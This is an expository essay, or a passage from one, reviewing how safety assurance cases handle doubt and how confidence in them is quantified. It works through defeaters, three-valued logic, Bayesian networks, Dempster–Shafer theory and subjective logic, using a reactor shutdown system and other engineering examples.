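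The developer is best placed to find defeaters but has the least reason to want them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team could build a "countercase", an argument that the system is not safe, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed. People also disagree about whether the finished case should show these debates. Natarajan Shankar, a colleague of Rushby's, says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". The tool can hide the defeaters for readers who agree with him, but an inspector who sees only the brief has to trust that a debate took place.

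Some doubts remain at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby grade them by the risk they pose:

- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the developer has to remove it or reduce the risk.
- A *minor* doubt is acceptable alone, but many like it might not be. For example, when a static analysis cannot settle some question about the code, an engineer may settle it by reading, and might make a mistake. Ten such questions may be tolerable and a hundred may not.
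- Minor doubts are *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- *Negligible* doubts, such as an analyser's warnings about programming style, do not matter even in large numbers.

When the tool checks whether a case is complete, it treats accepted residual doubts as refuted. A case with ten residual doubts can therefore get the same logical verdict as a case with none. The list of doubts shows the difference, but someone has to read it and judge whether ten is too many, and the deductive steps don't help with that judgement.

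### Counting the doubts that people have removed

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, use defeaters, or reasons for doubting a claim, to measure confidence. They draw on "eliminative induction", Francis Bacon's idea from 1620 that people should come to trust a hypothesis by ruling out the ways it could be wrong. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea in the twentieth century. If people have identified n reasons for doubting a claim and eliminated i of them, he called i/n the claim's "Baconian probability".

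Goodenough and colleagues look for three kinds of doubt, or defeaters. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a failed shutdown during commissioning. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the test report covers an older version of the program. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound, for instance that the simulated demands may have been unrealistic.

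Goodenough and colleagues use the example of trying to show that none of a program's four blocks of code contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. A short proof eliminates the one undercutting defeater, that the inference might be invalid. The three undermining defeaters are that the testers might have misjudged the result, tested the wrong version or misrecorded which blocks ran. None of these has been eliminated yet, so the total is four of eight defeaters eliminated, written 4/8. Goodenough and colleagues leave the fraction unsimplified because 4/8 means that four doubts remain, while 1/2 would mean that only one does.

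A Baconian probability records how many of the identified defeaters have been eliminated, not the chance that the claim is true. If each of the program's four blocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the program has about a 99.6 per cent chance of being free of them before any test. A test that clears three blocks raises that chance only to 99.9 per cent, but it raises the count of eliminated rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues think the count better explains why the test should make people more confident. The count records how much of the program has been examined, which makes it closer to Keynes's idea of weight than to a probability. But somebody deciding whether to run the program would also want to know the chance that it is free of egregious errors.

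The count can mislead badly when doubts differ in gravity. Compare two shutdown systems whose developers have each listed ten doubts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts eliminated | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| What remains | The specification may give a wrong temperature limit | Five small questions about rarely used code |
| Chance that a remaining doubt defeats the safety claim | 20 per cent | 0.1 per cent for each, so at most 0.5 per cent in all |

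System A has the better score but is about forty times as likely to have a problem that matters. The figures are invented, but the doubts in any real project will vary in seriousness.

The score also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. If a careful reviewer finds five new doubts about System A, its score drops from 9/10 to 9/15, even though the system is no worse and people understand it better. The developer of System B could raise its score from 5/10 to 95/100 by listing and answering 90 trivial doubts. Using the score as a target would therefore reward developers for listing doubts that are easy to answer.

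Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say that a proper score should account for how likely or important each defeater is, but leave that to later work. They also show that the same test of their small program scores 3/4 if the doubts are about its blocks but 1/2 if they are about the two paths through it, so scores from different arguments are not comparable. And because a defeater is either eliminated or not, once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt, another 15,000 do not raise the score. Weighting the doubts would fix much of this, but assessors would have to judge how probable and how serious each doubt is, and those are most of the estimates that a Bayesian asks for.

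The list of doubts is more useful than the fraction. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a report that engineers successfully used eliminative argumentation for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, and they allow the method in Assurance 2.0 without the fraction. A developer can write "the system is unsafe" as a defeater, refute every way in which it could be true and conclude that the system is safe. The logic is valid, but the developer still needs a side claim that the list of ways is complete.

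### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly (who developed GSN), John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed that developers write two arguments. Developers would explain how they have dealt with each hazard in a safety argument, and why people should believe that argument in a separate confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that mixing the two makes the result larger and "often rambling", and that readers lose sight of its structure.

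In the diagram of the safety argument, a small marker on a step, a piece of evidence or a note about context shows that the confidence argument applies there. According to Goodenough and colleagues, the developer argues at a marked step that there is credible support for the inference, that people have identified its weaknesses and that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. In the shutdown case, a marker might be on the arrow from the 4,600 tests to the reliability claim. The developer could then argue that the simulator's signals match recordings from the plant, that no recording includes a large pipe break because the plant has never had one, and that this gap is acceptable because a second system without a computer would also shut the reactor down.

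Rushby grants that the separation makes cases easier to read, but he objects to the extra claims. He thinks that if a confidence claim states a condition the step needs, it belongs in the main argument as an ordinary subclaim, and that if it explains why the step is valid, a paragraph of text is enough. He knows of no established way to assess what any other confidence claim contributes, so developers cannot tell when they have enough and will be tempted to add more "just in case".

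His objection is convincing for the realism of the tests, because the reliability claim depends on that realism and a reader who skipped the marker would not learn of the condition. It is less convincing for routine matters, such as who calibrated the simulator's instruments, which most readers are happy to leave in a separate document. Goodenough and colleagues keep the two arguments apart but fill the confidence argument with defeaters and the evidence against them, so each claim in it at least has a clear purpose.

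### True, false or uncertain

In Rushby's scheme, an assessor either accepts a claim at the bottom of the argument or does not, and she sets her own threshold for accepting it. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, try to define that threshold. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. They distrust probabilities because a probability doesn't show how much the person who assigned it knew. Instead, they have the assessor classify each claim as true, false or uncertain, and she may choose true or false only if the knowledge behind the claim is strong.

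| Criterion | What strong knowledge requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | There is enough representative evidence, it consistently points one way, and people have looked for evidence against the claim |
| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and hidden assumptions |
| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence |
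| Method | People used a recognised method correctly, or independent experts have approved a new one |

The developer's record in the shutdown example would fail because it is too short and comes from an interested party. The independent static analysis would do better.

Even when knowledge is not strong, an assessor may treat a claim as an assumption if somebody can control it. There must be a reliable way to enforce the claim, or to detect that it has become false and respond. Otherwise, it must be reasonable to require somebody else to control it. For instance, an engineer who is unsure whether the simulator covered all the signals that real demands produce might add a monitor that trips the reactor whenever a signal falls outside the tested range. The engineer then need not find out whether such signals will ever occur, because the plant will be safe if they do.

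Hafver and colleagues also have their own rule for side claims. They think side claims should behave differently from subclaims because a side claim concerns whether the step works at all, and if it is false or uncertain, nobody can learn anything from the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the two work the same way in ordinary logic, where "if W, then S implies C" is equivalent to "if W and S, then C".

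| Side claim | Subclaims taken together | Claim above, for Hafver and colleagues | Claim above, in Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unsupported |
| True | False | False | Unsupported |
| False or uncertain | Anything | Uncertain | Unsupported |

The methods differ in substance only where the side claim is true and the subclaims are false. Bloomfield and colleagues, with good reason, do not call the claim above false in that case. In the timing argument for the shutdown system, one subclaim is that the first stage takes at most 3 milliseconds. Suppose it sometimes takes 3.5, but the third stage never takes more than 1, though the developer allowed 2. The subclaim is false, but the system still responds within 10 milliseconds. The rule Hafver and colleagues propose is safe only where the claim above could not be true unless the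 subclaims were.

Their own example meets that condition. A company claims that a machine-learning tool can find cracks in photographs of a structure as well as an expert can by inspecting the structure close up. The direct evidence is that the tool and the experts find about the same share of the cracks in a set of test images. Hafver and colleagues suppose that there is strong knowledge of this. The side claim is that experts do as well with photographs as they do on site, and somebody raises the defeater that experts might find more cracks on the real surface. For example, the tool and the experts might each find 90 of 100 cracks in the photographs, while experts on site would find 97. Since nobody has strong knowledge either way, the side claim is uncertain, and so is the main claim.

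The example works well because a reader could easily have looked no further than the good test results. It also shows the next step, having experts inspect the same surfaces both ways. But the method is severe, because Hafver and colleagues think that nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains, and one uncertain claim at the bottom usually makes the top claim uncertain too. A project with one trivial uncertainty gets the same verdict as a project with fifty serious ones. They mention a version with probabilities that would show which uncertainties matter most, but advise against it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. They have not yet tried the method on a real case. The criteria also require a good deal of judgement, since two assessors could disagree about whether evidence is "representative" or its interpretation "uncontroversial".

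### Has the uncertainty only moved?

A sceptic can object that making a step deductive moves the uncertainty into the side claim without reducing it. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an assessor is certain of the two subclaims in the shutdown argument and 90 per cent confident in its conclusion, that the system will always shut the reactor down when it should. The developer then adds the side claim that the specification is right for every operating state. The assessor thinks this claim is 85 per cent likely to be true. If it is false, she thinks there is a one in three chance that the mistake concerns a state the plant will never enter, and so does no harm. Her confidence in the conclusion is still 0.85 + 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.90.

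Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that doubts now "have nowhere to hide". The engineers can see that the conclusion depends on the specification, so they go through the operating states one by one, find a wrong limit and correct it. If the assessor's confidence in the side claim rises to 0.97, her confidence in the conclusion rises to 0.98. The review, rather than the deductive form, reduced the uncertainty, but the engineers might never have held the review without the side claim.

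A side claim is useful when the developer words it as a definite fact that people can check. Norton thinks every good induction depends on facts of this kind. Anybody can make any step deductive by adding "if these subclaims are true, so is the conclusion", but this doesn't help an engineer decide what to investigate, even though it is logically valid. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers use "something missing here" as a side claim to remind themselves of a gap while a case is incomplete.

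Claims of completeness are the hardest to check, and most safety cases need at least one. When a developer divides an argument by hazards, the side claim has to be that the list includes every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evidence might be that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. But a diligent team can miss a hazard. The step from "they looked carefully" to "they found everything" is as inductive as any step in an old-fashioned safety case, though it is now at the bottom of the argument. Rushby intends all the uncertainty to end up there, so the sceptic is right about where it goes.

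Rushby also considers a sharper form of the objection. Suppose the plant has twelve operating states and the engineers have checked the specification for eleven. They could accept that the specification is right for all twelve on thin evidence, which keeps the step above deductive. Or they could claim only that it is right for the eleven, on strong evidence, which makes the step above inductive. The doubt is the same either way. Rushby says he prefers the first option for a pragmatic reason, which is that people have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps and none for inductive ones.

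In this example, though, his choice makes the doubt harder to see. Unlike a reader who sees "eleven of twelve", one who finds "all twelve" among the settled facts has no reason to ask about the twelfth state. The developer can fix this by recording as a defeater that nobody has checked the twelfth state, and then either checking it or openly accepting the doubt. Listing the doubt makes it visible, and a developer could do that just as well in an argument with inductive steps.

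Some engineers accept steps that allow exceptions. Goodenough and colleagues treat each step of a safety case as a claim of the form "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T and so on". They deliberately keep the "and so on" because they think nobody ever has the complete set of exceptions. The GSN standard also lets people record challenges to an argument, but it leaves the effect of a successful challenge to expert judgement, whereas Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for it. Engineers who hold this view can agree with Rushby that doubts should be written down, but they disagree with him about whether a step that allows exceptions must be written as if it had none.

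An experiment could help settle that disagreement. Researchers could plant the same error, such as a wrong limit for one operating state, in two versions of a safety case. One group of assessors would get the version with deductive steps, and another would get the version with inductive steps and a list of doubts. If the deductive form exposes weaknesses as its supporters expect, more of the first group should find the error. Rushby wrote in 2015 that his proposal needed experiments, although he mainly had in mind testing whether developers could construct such arguments at all.

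## Whether calculated confidence can be trusted

An assessor may accept every step of a safety case and still have a small doubt about each. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate the resulting doubt about the top claim. Most of the mathematics is uncontroversial, but there is dispute over whether a regulator can learn anything reliable about the system from a result such as "94 per cent".

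### A probability in the claim and a probability about it

The claim that the shutdown system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 contains a probability. An assessor may also be 95 per cent confident that the claim is true, which is a probability about the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first internal and the second external. Engineers calculate internal probabilities using reliability theory. For example, if a shutdown needs both the computer and the control rods, and each fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000, the shutdown fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The external probability is how strongly someone believes the result, including that the engineers applied the theory correctly.

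A decision may need both. Suppose the system would fail on 1 demand in 10 if the claim were false. The assessor's probability of a failure on the next demand is then up to

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 170. Most of this comes from her 5 per cent doubt about the claim. Someone who remembered only "1 in 1,000" would think a failure about six times less likely than she does. The disputed methods mostly calculate external probabilities.

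### Two subclaims at 90 per cent

If a parent claim needs both of its subclaims to be true, and the subclaims are independent, an assessor whose confidence in each is 0.9 can multiply 0.9 × 0.9 to get 0.81. This product rule extends to any number of independent subclaims.

If the parent needs both but she does not know how they depend on each other, she can add her doubts instead. Each doubt is 0.1, so the chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most 0.2, and her confidence in the parent should be at least 0.80. The worst case is that the two subclaims are never false together, so that neither doubt overlaps the other. With n subclaims, this sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of at least

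1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where each d is a doubt, or 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1. Mathematicians call it a Fréchet bound.

If instead either subclaim would be enough to establish the parent, and the errors are independent, the probability that both subclaims are false is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so her confidence in the parent is 0.99.

| What the parent claim needs | Errors independent | Dependence unknown |
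|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Either subclaim | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1 |

Her doubt about the parent could therefore be 0.20 or 0.01, with the same confidence in the same subclaims. The answer depends on how she reads the structure, and the diagram may not show which reading is right. Suppose a developer supports the claim "the program has no dangerous fault" with one subclaim about static analysis and another about testing. Two analysts would draw the same diagram of this argument even if they read it differently. One may think either method would have found any dangerous fault. The other may think the claim needs both, because the analysis finds faults in the logic and the tests find faults in the timing.

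### Bayesian networks and arguments with two legs

ONR asks for what engineers call a multi-legged argument, with one leg about how the developer produced a system and another about independent checks. An error in one leg is not supposed to affect the other, so that confidence rises as in the bottom row of the table. But the legs often share something, such as the specification.

A Bayesian network lets an analyst include that dependence. She draws a variable for each thing she is unsure about, with arrows to whatever depends on it, and gives each variable a table of probabilities. Software then applies Bayes' rule to the whole network. In the following small example, with invented figures, the variables are the specification, the system, the test results and the static analysis:

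- There is a 10 per cent chance that the specification is so vague that testers and analysts would accept almost anything. In that case both the tests and the analysis always succeed.
- The system is safe with probability 0.95 if the specification is precise and 0.5 if it is vague.
- Given a precise specification, a safe system always passes its tests but gets a clean analysis only 60 per cent of the time, because the analysis tool raises false alarms. An unsafe system passes its tests 5 per cent of the time and gets a clean analysis 10 per cent of the time.

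Multiplying along each row gives the probability of each combination.

| Specification | System | Before any evidence | And the tests succeed | And the analysis is clean too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Safe | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.513 |
| Precise | Unsafe | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Vague | Safe | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Vague | Unsafe | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.613 |

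The assessor starts with a confidence of 0.855 + 0.050 = 0.905 that the system is safe. After the tests, this rises to 0.905 / 0.957, or about 0.945. After the clean analysis, it falls to 0.563 / 0.613, or about 0.918, even though a clean analysis without the tests would have raised it slightly, from 0.905 to 0.912. A clean report is more common with a vague specification than with a precise one, so it makes her suspect that the specification is vague, in which case the successful tests would be very weak evidence of safety.

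Bev Littlewood and David Wright found the same effect in 2007, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, which uses a Bayesian network to combine two legs of a safety argument, testing and formal verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, an entirely favourable second leg lowered confidence in the claim. They left open how often this would happen with real experts and real systems. Combining one number for each leg would not reveal the effect, because it depends on what the legs share.

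The analyst has to supply that knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety argument does not record such dependencies, so drawing the network "requires a creative act" and software cannot derive it from the argument. They also admit that the probabilities in their own example are "plucked from the air".

That example, a version of Rushby's model of testing with a poor oracle, also shows how easily a mistake in a network's output can go unnoticed. The published result is that an incorrect system passes its tests 33 per cent of the time, which cannot be right because the input table never gives an incorrect system more than a 30 per cent chance of passing. Those inputs give about 14 per cent. If reviewers first check that the specification is testable, they give about 8 per cent, not the published 13. The practical advice to examine the oracle closely still holds, but an assessor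 who based a decision on the 33 per cent would have relied on a wrong number.

### Leaving room for ignorance

A single number such as 0.5 does not show how much evidence lies behind it, which Keynes called the weight of the evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an assessor show when she has little evidence. She divides one unit of belief into a part for the claim, a part against it and a part she leaves uncommitted.

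Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues applied the theory to safety cases in 2013. In their example, the claim is that a hazard has a probability of less than one in a million. The evidence is test results and a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the hazard to the failures that could cause it.

| | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test results | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
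| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

An analyst combines them by multiplying each entry in the first row by each entry in the second. Three products favour the claim, because at least one source supports it and the other does not oppose it: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. In two products, the sources contradict each other: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. Dempster's rule discards these two and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so the belief for the claim is 0.66 / 0.81, or 0.815.

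Discarding contradictions can have strange results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 99 per cent chance of meningitis and a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99 per cent chance of concussion and a 1 per cent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule gives it a probability of 100 per cent. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) reports Audun Jøsang's reply that confusion about the rule comes mainly from misreading the kind of situation an analyst wants to model. His reply defends the mathematics, but the analyst still has to work out which kind of situation she is modelling.

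Jøsang's own system, subjective logic, has the same three parts, which he calls belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It adds a base rate, which is the share of the uncertainty that is added to belief to give a single probability. An analyst can calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty from r successes and s failures by dividing r, s and 2 respectively by r + s + 2. In an experiment by Herd and colleagues, an image classifier recognised 500 construction signs and missed 10, which gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004. With a base rate of a half, the single probability is 0.979, which is also the result of Carnap's formula with λ = 2.

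They then work out an opinion on whether the classifier meets its safety requirements. This depends on the assumption that the camera is working within its limits, to which they give a probability of about 0.911. If the assumption holds, the classifier is right with probability 0.979. If it fails, they know nothing about what will happen and use 0.5. Ordinary probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94.

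Their published opinion has a belief of 0.89, a disbelief of 0.018 and an uncertainty of 0.092, which they turn into a single probability of 0.98. Reaching 0.98 requires counting nearly all the uncertainty in favour of the claim, although they split it evenly in each input. An even split would again give 0.94. The three parts show that nearly a tenth of the total is uncommitted, but a reader who sees only the final number may think the doubt is 2 per cent when it could as reasonably be 6.

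Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, extend the approach to systems in use. They tested it in a driving simulator on a component that detects traffic cones. A monitor checks ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the component misses at least half of the nearby cones. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of 9/12 that the component is meeting its target, a disbelief of 1/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.

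The method then deliberately departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose the earlier record was 95 good frames and 5 violations, giving a belief in the claim of 0.931. Adding the new frames to the record would lower that belief only to 0.929. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want a violation to have an immediate effect, so they also move some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Moving a twelfth of the belief would lower it to 0.85.

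This makes sense as an alarm, because an operator should react to a missed cone before the statistics have changed much. It works less well as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, partly because the result depends on how many frames the analyst chooses to group together. If the monitor looked at twenty frames at a time, one violation would give a disbelief of only 1/22, and the penalty would be about half as large. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but a cone hidden behind another in one group may well be hidden in the next.

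### NASA's review of twelve methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers presented their method as a way to judge whether a system was safe enough to put into service.

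Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each paper's example and then changed some details to see whether the answer remained plausible. For nine methods, they found a case where it did not. Of the other three papers, two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that was a poor basis for variations.

They also looked for evidence that the methods give trustworthy answers, and found two studies:

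- Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 Master's students to assess some simple arguments on a verbal scale. A student who assessed the same argument twice typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category from one time to the next, and the method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the method's parameters, and the students could all have been wrong.
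- Sunil Nair and colleagues gave 21 safety experts a presentation about their method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. This measures what the experts expected, not whether they were right.

The counterexamples are more informative. One uses the Dempster–Shafer method of Ayoub and colleagues, which averages the support for each hazard to get the support for the whole system. Graydon and Holloway gave the system 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof that the developer has eliminated the hazard provides support of 0.8. For the last, the fault tree and the tests provide support of 0.815. The average is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.801.

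Suppose somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it should. Support for the claim about that hazard falls to 0.05, but the average falls only to 0.765. Or suppose all the proofs are sound, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows. The average is then 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its support. Here the uncertainty is below 0.1, so both cases pass. Yet the first has a hazard with no good evidence that it is controlled, and the second has a hazard that is known to keep occurring.

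The method also depends on how the analyst describes the hazards. If she treats the first nineteen as a single hazard, the case with the faulty proof has three hazards instead of 21, and the average becomes (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3, or 0.555. The system and the evidence have not changed. (Graydon and Holloway give 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3. With the right figure, the method would probably still accept the case, but their objection that the description affects the answer stands.)

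Another counterexample is a Bayesian network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues. It models the claim that a system is safe because the developer has eliminated hazards A and B, assuming the list of hazards is complete. With 85 per cent confidence that the list is complete, the network gives 89.5 per cent confidence in safety. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent gives 90.0 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent gives 86.4 per cent. An assessor who was almost sure that the list was incomplete would be very unlikely to be 86 per cent confident in the system based on that list.

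Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite problem, according to Graydon and Holloway. An assessor who has at least "high confidence" that the developer has dealt with each of twenty hazards can end up with "very low confidence" in the system, because the method multiplies the confidence values together. This objection is weaker, since doubts do accumulate when every claim is necessary.

One of their cases concerns the method of Nair and colleagues, in which an assessor judges a hazard log by answering four questions. In this case, two engineers are known to be incompetent, but they work independently, a manager has documented this, and there are records of their attendance at workshops. The last question is whether there is information about the engineers' competence. There is a lot of it, all unfavourable, so the answer is yes and the log gets a very high score. The formula works as intended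 here, but the questions are flawed.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could fail in unusual cases and still be more accurate on average than unaided judgement. But they say whoever proposes the method must show this with experiments or historical studies. Until somebody does, they see no plausible justification for relying on such a method to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

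### The reply of December 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby answered with a new method. They had earlier offered the product and sum-of-doubts rules for Assurance 2.0, but no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument. With 100 bottom-level claims, each with a confidence of 0.99, the product rule gives about 0.37 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0. The results also depend very little on how the developer arranged the argument, so they are little help in judging whether one argument is better than another.

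In the new method, an assessor considers every situation, consistent with what she knows, in which the parent claim would be false. Bloomfield and Rushby call these situations "concerns". Each subclaim eliminates some of them, and the right calculation depends on how the sets of eliminated concerns overlap.

**Diverse** subclaims address the same concerns by different means. In one example, testing and static analysis both support the claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault might activate. If confidence is 0.95 from the tests and 0.90 from the analysis, and the errors are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts (0.05 × 0.10) to get 0.005, so her confidence is 0.995.

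**Partitioned** subclaims each cover a separate group of situations. Suppose 60 per cent of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30 per cent from hazard 2 alone and 10 per cent from everything else, and confidence in the subclaims is 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. The assessor takes a weighted average: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

When one subclaim eliminates every concern that another does, the second is contained in the first and adds nothing, so the assessor uses the higher of the two confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a cautious lower limit on confidence for diverse subclaims when nobody can justify treating their errors as independent.

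**Cumulative** subclaims each assume the ones before. For example, the shutdown system detects a rise in pressure, orders a shutdown if it has detected the rise, and drops the rods if it has ordered the shutdown. The assessor multiplies together her confidence in each subclaim, given that the earlier ones are true. This is the product rule again, which is exactly right here. Bloomfield and Rushby take their own example from a safety case for AI.

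The rules give very different results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| Product, if independent | 0.61 |
| Cumulative, if the later two are 0.89 and 0.95 given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
| Partitioned, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained | at least 0.90 |
| Diverse | 0.997 |

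Whichever rule applies, the assessor multiplies the result by her confidence in the side claim. She may also reduce it if she thinks the step itself is weak. Where subclaims depend on one another in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for that part of the argument. They reject Dempster–Shafer methods, which they think are meant to test an argument's logic, look for doubts and measure its strength all at once.

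Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer to the counterexamples is that an assessor should calculate confidence only after establishing that the argument is logically sound and dealing with the defeaters. A case would fail at that stage if the proof for one hazard used the wrong premises, even if the other nineteen proofs were good. This is a good answer where a subclaim is clearly unsupported, but it helps less where the assessor accepts a subclaim despite real doubts. If nineteen hazards have a confidence of 0.99 and the twentieth has 0.70, an average with equal weights is still about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby say that putting numbers on subclaims will draw attention to such weak points, but this depends on the assessor checking the individual numbers as well as the average.

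For the hazard list, multiplying by confidence in the side claim avoids the absurd result. If confidence in the combined subclaims is 90 per cent, confidence in safety is 76.5 per cent when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and 89.9 per cent when confidence in the list is 99.9 per cent. If confidence in the list were 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety would be 0.09 per cent, though the assessor would have rejected the argument before then.

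Graydon and Holloway had also shown that dividing a subclaim can change an average. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but if the analyst splits the first into ten, each still at 95, the average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because the parts of an argument usually follow natural divisions and a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. A better reply is that, under their formula, the average stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten parts together keep the weight of the subclaim they replaced. The counterexample works only with equal weights, so the analyst needs a reason for the weights she uses.

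### Where the new method can mislead

The weighted average is correct for some claims and wrong for others that sound almost the same. In the example with two hazards and "everything else", it gives 0.905. If the weights are the chances of each situation, that is the right confidence that the system will cope with whichever situation arises next. But a safety case often claims that the system will cope with *every* situation. That claim cannot be more probable than its least probable part, which is 0.80, and if the dependence between the parts is unknown, its probability could be as low as 0.65. An assessor who used the average for that claim would report less than half the doubt she should.

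Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the partitioned rule for arguments that divide a claim by hazard, component or operating condition. The rule is particularly doubtful for components, because if a shutdown needs the sensor, the computer and the rods, the chance that all three work is not the average of their individual chances.

Multiplying by confidence in the side claim can also err in the other direction, making the result too low. In the example of unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90 per cent confidence in the side claim that the tests and the analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent. They multiply 0.995 by 0.9 to get about 0.895, and conclude that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak. But the tests alone had given 0.95, so by this calculation the assessor would do better to leave out the analysis.

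The assessor should not lose confidence in the tests merely because the analysis may repeat their mistakes. If the two are not independent, at worst the analysis adds nothing and her confidence stays at 0.95. Weighting both possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.99. Her confidence falls here only because of the formula, whereas with the vague specification the clean analysis gave her a real reason to doubt the tests.

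The same problem affects the hazard list. A confidence of 0.09 per cent in safety would mean near certainty that the system is unsafe, but the assessor has learned only that the argument is worthless, and the system might still be safe. Multiplying by her confidence in the side claim gives a lower limit on her confidence in safety, based on what the argument establishes. Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic would express this better, by leaving nearly all the belief uncommitted.

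### Judgement and the missing check against outcomes

In every method, somebody has to supply the confidence in each piece of evidence and decide whether subclaims are diverse, partitioned or cumulative, how much weight each deserves and what they might have in common. Graydon and Holloway add that few of the papers explain how to use the resulting figure. A regulator who learns that confidence is 80 per cent does not know whether that is enough.

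Bloomfield and Rushby accept most of this. They want the numbers to supplement the logical assessment and the search for defeaters. An assessor can use the calculation to see which part of an argument contributes most of the doubt, or whether a cheaper kind of evidence would be enough for a less critical system. She can also try several rules for combining confidence. If two subclaims have a confidence of 0.49 each, treating them as diverse gives 0.74, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98, depending on how they overlap. The overlap is worth investigating only if her decision would differ between the two ends of that range. For this purpose, the figures only need to be roughly right relative to one another.

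Using a calculated figure as the reason to accept a system is more demanding, because the figure then has to match reality. Graydon and Holloway found no method that anyone had checked against accidents or failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no such check for their new method. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues compared their component's output with the true positions of the cones, but only in simulation, and they did not test whether claims with higher calculated confidence were true more often.

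Graydon and Holloway suggest studying whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but equally acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Agreement alone would not show that a method can be trusted, because a method that always gave "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

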